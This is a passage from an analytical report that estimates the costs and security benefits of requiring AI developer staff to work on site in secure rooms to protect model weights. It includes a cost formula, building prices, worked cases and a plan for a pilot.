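If the mandate blocks half of all attempts, attempts would have to more than double to leave the developer worse off. If it blocks only 10%, a rise of just over 11% is enough. A mandate that leaves laptops connected to the internet probably blocks few attempts by insiders, so a little resentment could make it counterproductive.

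The loss of knowledge to rivals is a stronger objection. If the hypothetical developer acted alone, an estimated 68 extra people would leave in the first year. They couldn't memorise the weights, but they could remember which methods worked. A mandate meant to protect research secrets could therefore spread some of those secrets, and much of this would be legal. The damage depends on where people go, because a foreign government may find it easier to steal a secret from a start-up with weak security than from the developer that lost the researcher.

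Security teams also need to monitor departing employees. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* notes that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. If a mandate makes dozens of people look for other jobs at once, the security team has to check the recent activity of more employees just when morale is worst.

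### What cheaper safeguards leave undone

Managed devices, which are laptops that the employer owns, configures and monitors, let staff keep their days at home. They would have addressed the personal-device problems in both Pentagon audits. They make attacks by outsiders harder and leave a record when an insider steals, but the record helps only if someone reads it. Ding used a company laptop on a network that logged file transfers, and nobody acted on the logs for over a year.

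A ban on remote access to weights puts them out of reach of a hacked home laptop. Staff may lose few or no days of working from home, as in the earlier example of three jobs. But research secrets stay on ordinary systems, and a hacker who gets into those systems may be able to reach the weights from there if the networks connect.

Two-person approval means that nobody can copy the weights or change their protections alone. A thief can't do either with one stolen password, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The intern's favour shows that colleagues can be careless. Approval works best when the second person sees exactly what will leave the network and requests are rare enough to read properly, but it can't stop people from passing on ideas they already know.

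The extra benefit of a mandate should be measured against the cheaper safeguards: managed devices, a ban on remote access to weights, two-person approval and in-person identity checks. Its extra cost should be measured against the present working pattern. The table gives invented annual chances that someone steals a developer's weights.

| Route | None of these safeguards | Cheaper safeguards | Cheaper safeguards and a mandate |
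|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked devices and remote-access software | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| False hires | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Trusted staff | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Total | 7.0% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Compared with no safeguards, the full package cuts the risk by 6 percentage points, but the mandate accounts for only 1.1 of them. A developer that credits the mandate with all 6 would overstate its benefit more than fivefold. Nobody has good data on any of these figures, and the real ones could be very different. The mandate's share would be larger against a leading state's intelligence service, which might get past managed devices and remote logins quite easily.

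If an AI agent inside the protected network can send data to the internet, the location of the person directing it makes no difference. The developer has to restrict the agent's connections whether or not staff must work on site.

### Who should have to come in

The case for requiring presence is strongest for people who can copy the weights or change the systems that protect them. A developer can't take back stolen weights, and two-person approval is harder to fake when both people are in the same room. If the developer follows the stricter of RAND's experts, this group would number in the low tens, so even generous extra pay would be a small part of the budget.

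For researchers who know valuable secrets but can't copy the weights, requiring on-site work is worthwhile only if the developer expects a capable state to target them at home. Hacked laptops and hidden cameras are then realistic threats, and a secure room protects against both during working hours. Against ordinary criminals or a rival company, managed devices and tighter access lists should provide most of the same protection while driving fewer researchers to competitors. A developer could also limit the rule to a few projects and lift it for each one when its results become public.

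Fully remote staff who do no protected work need an in-person identity check but not an on-site mandate. The same goes for recruiters and administrators, except that they would have to attend the occasional meeting about an unannounced project on site. A developer should shorten its access lists before deciding how many desks the secure site needs, because people it removes no longer have to come in.

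## Calculating the cost for one AI developer

In the worked cases below, a mandate that covers a whole research division costs over ten times as much as one that covers only the people who handle model weights. Several inputs are invented and others come from ordinary employers, so the totals are rough and more useful for comparing designs than for setting a budget.

### The formula

The yearly cost to the developer, *C*, is:

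*C* = *N*[*s*·*p*·*v*·*W* + (1 − *p*)·*d*·*R* − *g*·*V* + *K*]

| Term | Meaning | Where a value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of staff the mandate covers | Access lists |
| *s* | Share of them who lose home days | Badge records and the sorting of tasks |
| *p* | Part of the lost flexibility that the developer makes good in pay, from 0 to 1 | The developer's own choice |
| *v* | Share of pay that staff would give up to keep their home days | Studies of willingness to pay |
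| *W* | Average yearly pay, including stock | Company accounts |
| *d* | Extra departures a year if the developer pays nothing, as a share of *N* | Studies of return-to-office mandates |
| *R* | Cost of one departure | Estimated below |
| *g* | Change in output after subtracting time lost in the secure room | Studies of home working and the 20-minute example |
| *V* | Value of one person's work for a year | At least *W*, or the developer wouldn't employ them |
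| *K* | Yearly cost of the site and of closures, per person | Building prices and the closure estimate |

Everything in the brackets is an average per covered person, and multiplying by *N* gives the total. The output term is subtracted because a rise in output lowers the cost. If output falls, *g* is negative and the cost goes up.

### Pay and departures are one loss

Suppose an engineer who earns $1 million values her home days at $70,000 a year. If the developer raises her pay enough to make up for losing them, she has no more reason to leave than before. If it doesn't raise her pay, she either accepts the loss or leaves. The developer may have to cover the cost of the raise or of her departure, but it shouldn't budget for both in full, so *p* multiplies the pay term and 1 − *p* multiplies the departure term.

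Now take 1,000 staff who each earn $1 million, 300 of whom lose home days. The cost of full compensation depends on which estimate of their willingness to pay is right:

| Value of home days | Cost of full compensation |
|---|---|
| 7% of pay | $21 million |
| 15.8% of pay | $47 million |
| 25.6% of pay | $77 million |
| $61,000 each, whatever the pay | $18 million |

The last row takes the 25.6% that Cullen and colleagues estimated from job offers and applies it to their average offer of $239,000. The table uses the pay cut people would accept, not the larger raise they would need. With the raise, the third row would be $103 million.

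Without compensation, a 14% rise in the normal attrition rate of 10% would increase annual departures from 100 to 114. If each extra departure costs a year's pay, the total is $14 million. The developer would bear either this cost or the $21 million in compensation, or a mixture of the two, but not the full $35 million. If it compensated staff for half the loss, it would spend $10.5 million on extra pay and $7 million on departures, or $17.5 million in total.

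In this case, it is cheaper for the developer to pay nothing and let people leave. Full compensation at 7% would be cheaper only if each departure cost more than $1.5 million. Paying nothing doesn't make the loss smaller, because the staff who stay bear most of it.

Changes in output can easily matter more than either. If *V* equals *W*, a 1% change in everyone's output is worth $10 million, so a 1.4% fall would cost as much as all 14 departures.

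### Better figures for pay and replacement

The $1 million is a little low for Anthropic, where Kabir's monthly figure comes to $1.28 million a year. DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* that stock made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion the company spent on staff in the third quarter of 2026. The remaining cash pay works out at about $450,000 a year per person. Seven percent of total pay is $90,000, or $32,000 if staff compare home days with their cash pay alone. Both are well below the $202,000 that 15.8% of total pay would imply. The cases below use $90,000.

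Most published estimates of the cost of replacing an employee are for ordinary jobs. A 2012 review by the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, put the typical cost at 16% of yearly pay for jobs that pay $30,000 or less, and found that the percentage tends to be higher for very well-paid and senior jobs. For an employee paid $1.28 million a year, 16% would be about $205,000, which is probably a minimum.

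Formal training is a small part of the cost. Rogelberg cites an industry average of 33 hours and just over $1,250 per employee, and 33 hours of an Anthropic employee's time is worth about $20,000. She also notes that employers often have to pay new recruits more than existing staff in the same job.

The empty post may cost less than it seems, because the developer saves the leaver's pay as well as losing their work. If the work is worth the same as the pay (*V* = *W*), the two cancel out, but the developer still loses work while the successor learns the job. Suppose the successor does half a normal job for six months, and recruiting, interviews and the handover cost $200,000. The departure then costs $520,000. If a person's work is instead worth three times their pay, the slow start costs $960,000 and a 63-day vacancy costs $440,000, which brings the total to $1.6 million with the same $200,000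 included. One year's pay, $1.28 million, falls between these results and serves as the middle value for *R*.

### What the building costs

Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot for a SCIF. It doesn't break the range down, so it is hard to tell what the lower prices leave out.

The National Security Agency's budget document *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) prices a 760,000-square-foot operations building at Fort Meade, built entirely to SCIF standards, at $751 per square foot for the building alone. Parking, utilities, protection against attack, supervision and a 5% contingency bring the estimate to $885 million, and the planned appropriations add up to $965 million. Another $193.5 million of equipment comes from other budgets. Together, the appropriations and equipment come to about $1,520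 per square foot, about twice the price of the building alone.

DoD (2026) warns of the same problem in its *Facilities Pricing Guide*, whose unit costs for new buildings exclude design, contingency, supervision, intrusion-detection systems and pre-wired desks. The guide adds 9% for planning and design and 5% for contingency when estimating the cost of replacing a building. Adding the 6.5% that the National Security Agency uses for supervision brings the total increase to 22%, which still excludes intrusion-detection systems and pre-wired desks.

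Shielding against radio signals also adds a lot to the cost. USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), from the US Army Corps of Engineers, starts with the price of an ordinary office building and adds surcharges. For a 7,500-square-foot room without shielding, the surcharges are 80% for construction and 90% for security during construction, such as watching the builders, so the room costs 2.7 times as much as ordinary office space. Shielding raises the multiple to 3.5. Above 50,000 square feet, the multiple with shielding falls to 3.3 because some of the extra work doesn't grow with the building. The guidance expired in 2014, so its multiples are more useful than its dollar amounts.

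A developer could convert an existing building instead. The Pentagon has budgeted $35.5 million for SCIF modifications at one complex in Alabama. The budget doesn't give the floor area, so the figure shows only that a conversion can cost tens of millions of dollars.

Conversion may be the only practical choice for a company that triples in a year. Design of the Fort Meade building began in December 2021, and the agency expects to finish construction in November 2028. Nobody could reliably predict how many desks an AI developer will need in seven years. A private site could skip government accreditation, which Area Development says takes 12 to 18 months and possibly twice that under the new rules, but someone would still have to test the rooms.

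For the cases below, a site for 1,000 people has 200 square feet per person and costs $1,000 per square foot, or $200 million in total. Spread over ten years without interest, that is $20 million a year. Twenty guards at $100,000 each add $2 million, and closures add $13.8 million, by the earlier estimate. *K* is therefore about $36,000 per person a year. This excludes any rent the developer saves on its old offices. It also excludes the 12-person night crew proposed for restarting training runs, which would cost about $15 million a year unless its members did other useful work between failures.

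### Three cases

In all three cases, *W*, *V* and *R* are $1.28 million, the normal attrition rate is 10%, and the developer acts alone. Everyone covered spends the whole week in the secure room and loses 20 minutes a day there. Coming in instead of working at home is assumed to have no effect on output by itself, in line with the middle of the earlier range.

- **Already in person.** The mandate covers 1,000 people, of whom 950 come in every day and 50 sometimes work at home.
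- **Hybrid.** This is the earlier hypothetical developer, with 400 people in the office all week, 500 hybrid staff and 100 who are fully remote.
- **Weights only.** The mandate covers 50 people who can handle the weights, half of whom lose home days. Their smaller site costs $1,500 per square foot and needs five guards.

| | Already in person | Hybrid | Weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who lose home days | 50 | 600 | 25 |
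| Extra departures without compensation | 2 | 68 | 1 |
| Cost of those departures | $3 million | $87 million | $1 million |
| Time lost in the secure room | $53 million | $53 million | $3 million |
| Site and closures | $36 million | $36 million | $3 million |
| Total without compensation | $92 million | $176 million | $7 million |
| Total with full compensation instead | $94 million | $143 million | $8 million |

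The company whose staff already work in the office spends less on departures than the hybrid company, but it still pays for the room and for the time people lose in it. Its total cost of $92 million is about 7% of the covered staff's pay, compared with 14% at the hybrid company. It could cut the total to about $60 million by giving staff a separate internet computer at their desks and login keys that stay in the room. In the earlier example, these two changes reduced the lost time to eight minutes.

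At the hybrid company, compensating all staff looks cheaper than losing some of them, but only because of the remote staff. For the 500 hybrid staff, full compensation costs $45 million a year and prevents departures that would cost about $22 million. For the 100 remote staff, it costs $9 million and in theory prevents departures that would cost $64 million, but $90,000 a year probably would not persuade many of them to move house. Still, the developer could spend up to $640,000 on each remote employee before losing half of them became cheaper, so generous moving packages for this group make more sense than a raise for everyone.

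That conclusion is stronger over several years, because a raise costs the same every year, while most of the 68 departures would not recur. After three years, full compensation would have cost about $160 million, and the first-year departures would still have cost $87 million. If all its rivals adopted a mandate too, the hybrid company would lose 29 extra people instead of 68, and its first-year total would fall to $126 million.

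The weights-only case is so cheap mainly because it covers few people. It is also narrower than the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which puts systems that use the weights directly, to train, run or fine-tune a model or study its internals, into separate "Weight Enclaves". The standard also calls for the wider research network to be inside SCIF-type rooms, which makes it closer to the 1,000-person cases. Only people at the highest of five vetting levels may enter those rooms without an escort. The formula leaves out the cost of vetting and escorts, which would be far larger for 1,000 people than for 50.

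A small group of weight handlers can also become a bottleneck. If 200 researchers outside the room each lose an hour a week waiting for someone inside to run a test, the lost time equals the work of five full-time employees, worth about $6.4 million a year. That would nearly double the cost of this case.

The invented risks in the comparison with cheaper safeguards allow a rough estimate of how much a theft would have to cost the developer to justify these totals. In that comparison, a mandate cut the yearly chance of stolen weights by 1.1 percentage points, so spending $176 million a year would break even if a theft cost about $16 billion. If the weights-only version achieved only a third of that reduction, it would break even at $1.8 billion.

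### Which inputs change the answer

The next table starts from the hybrid case without compensation, at $176 million, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's work, *V* | $1.28 million to $6.6 million | $176 million to $455 million |
| Cost per departure, *R* | Half a year's pay to two years' pay | $133 million to $263 million |
| Time lost per day | 8 to 40 minutes | $144 million to $230 million |
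| Effect of presence on hybrid staff's output | +5% to −5% | $144 million to $208 million |
| Remote staff who leave | 25 to 75 | $144 million to $208 million |
| Normal attrition | 5% to 20% | $165 million to $198 million |
| Full price of the building per square foot | $350 to $1,520 | $163 million to $187 million |

The upper value for *V* is Anthropic's revenue per employee over the 12 months to September 2026, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It is almost certainly too high, because the revenue also depends on chips, and losing one employee wouldn't reduce sales by $6.6 million. The lower value may be too low, because it assumes that an employee is worth no more to the developer than what it pays them.

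Slow hiring also costs more when *V* is higher. In the earlier example, vacancies stayed open 12 days longer after a mandate. At that rate, a company that fills 600 posts a year would lose about 20 person-years of work. If *V* equals *W*, the pay saved while posts are vacant offsets the loss. If *V* is three times *W* and pay is $1.28 million, the delay costs about $50 million a year after subtracting the saved pay. The table does not include this cost.

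The building affects the total least, although it looks like the most obvious expense. Willingness to pay isn't in the table because it has no effect on the total when the developer pays no compensation. With full compensation, the total for the hybrid case would be $112 million if home days were worth $38,000 to each person, $210 million if they were worth 15.8% of pay and $286 million if they were worth 25.6%.

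### How delay could outweigh payroll

If everyone loses 4.2% of their working time, a six-month project takes about eight days longer. The formula includes only the cost of staff for those days, but releasing a model late can also reduce sales.

That loss could be large for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes, which is growth of about 25% a month. If such a company's growth were delayed by a month, its revenue would be about 20% lower than it would otherwise have been for as long as that growth rate lasted. For a developer with 1,000 staff and $6.6 million in revenue per employee, that is $1.3 billion over a year. A four-day delay would cost more in lost sales than the total cost of the hybrid case.

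This is close to a worst case. Sales aren't profit, growth at that rate can't last long, and much of it depends on chips and salespeople rather than on when a researcher finishes an experiment. If only a tenth of the growth depended on the delayed work, the delay would have to exceed a month for the lost sales to equal the cost of the mandate. But a badly managed move onto an isolated network could plausibly cause a delay that long.

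A delay can also be priced by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer that falls a month behind on methods therefore needs about 9% more computing power to match the model it would otherwise have had. On a $5 billion training budget, that is about $450 million. The developer would need less extra computing power if it could learn the missing methods from published work or from people it hires.

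A delay caused by lost working time measures the same loss as *g*·*V*, so the developer should count only one of them. A one-off stoppage while staff move into the new site isn't included in *g* and needs its own line in the budget.

### What a pilot should measure

Judging by the sensitivity table, the first things to estimate are the minutes people lose, what remote staff would do, and how long projects slip. A pilot can measure the lost minutes quite precisely. If 60 people worked in a secure room for eight weeks, and their average daily losses had a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the pilot would estimate the overall average to within about four minutes, which is worth about $10 million a year for 1,000 staff. If people lost an average of 20 minutes a day, the pilot would cost about $500,000 in lost time, plus the cost of the room.

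Some of the work can start before there is a room. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a lab's chief information security officer, recommends early steps that barely affect productivity, such as recording which websites staff use, with their consent, and laying network cables that nobody uses yet. The website records would show which documentation and software to copy onto the isolated network. At the same time, the developer can also record out-of-hours logins and ask each remote employee, in confidence, whether they would move and on what terms.

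For the pilot itself, the developer should pick whole teams at random from those that do protected work. Volunteers would probably mind the room less than their colleagues do, and splitting a team would mix the effect of the room with the effect of teammates who can't join a call. Half of the teams could go first while the others carry on as usual, and then they could swap. The main measurements would be:

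- trips out of the room, how long they take and what they are for
- hours that a file or piece of code waits for approval to enter the network
- time between a training run failing and someone restarting it, counted separately for nights and weekends
- hours that AI agents wait for a person to respond
- time that staff outside the room wait for someone inside

The second item could add the largest unexpected cost. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside the Weight Enclaves, so engineers there can run only code that has passed tests and been digitally signed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also ban AI coding assistants that run on outside systems at level 4 and above. Unlike most companies, an AI developer can run its own models inside the network, but the pilot should use the same version that staff would have after the mandate, because last year's model would exaggerate the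 loss.

Eight weeks is too short to measure departures, and 60 people are too few to detect a change in output of a few per cent. Requests to transfer to unprotected work would give an early warning of departures, though some people might ask to transfer just to get out of the pilot. The developer should decide beforehand what result would change its plans. For example, it might redesign the room if people lose more than 30 minutes a day, and limit the mandate to people who handle weights if restarting a failed run takes more than two hours longer than before.
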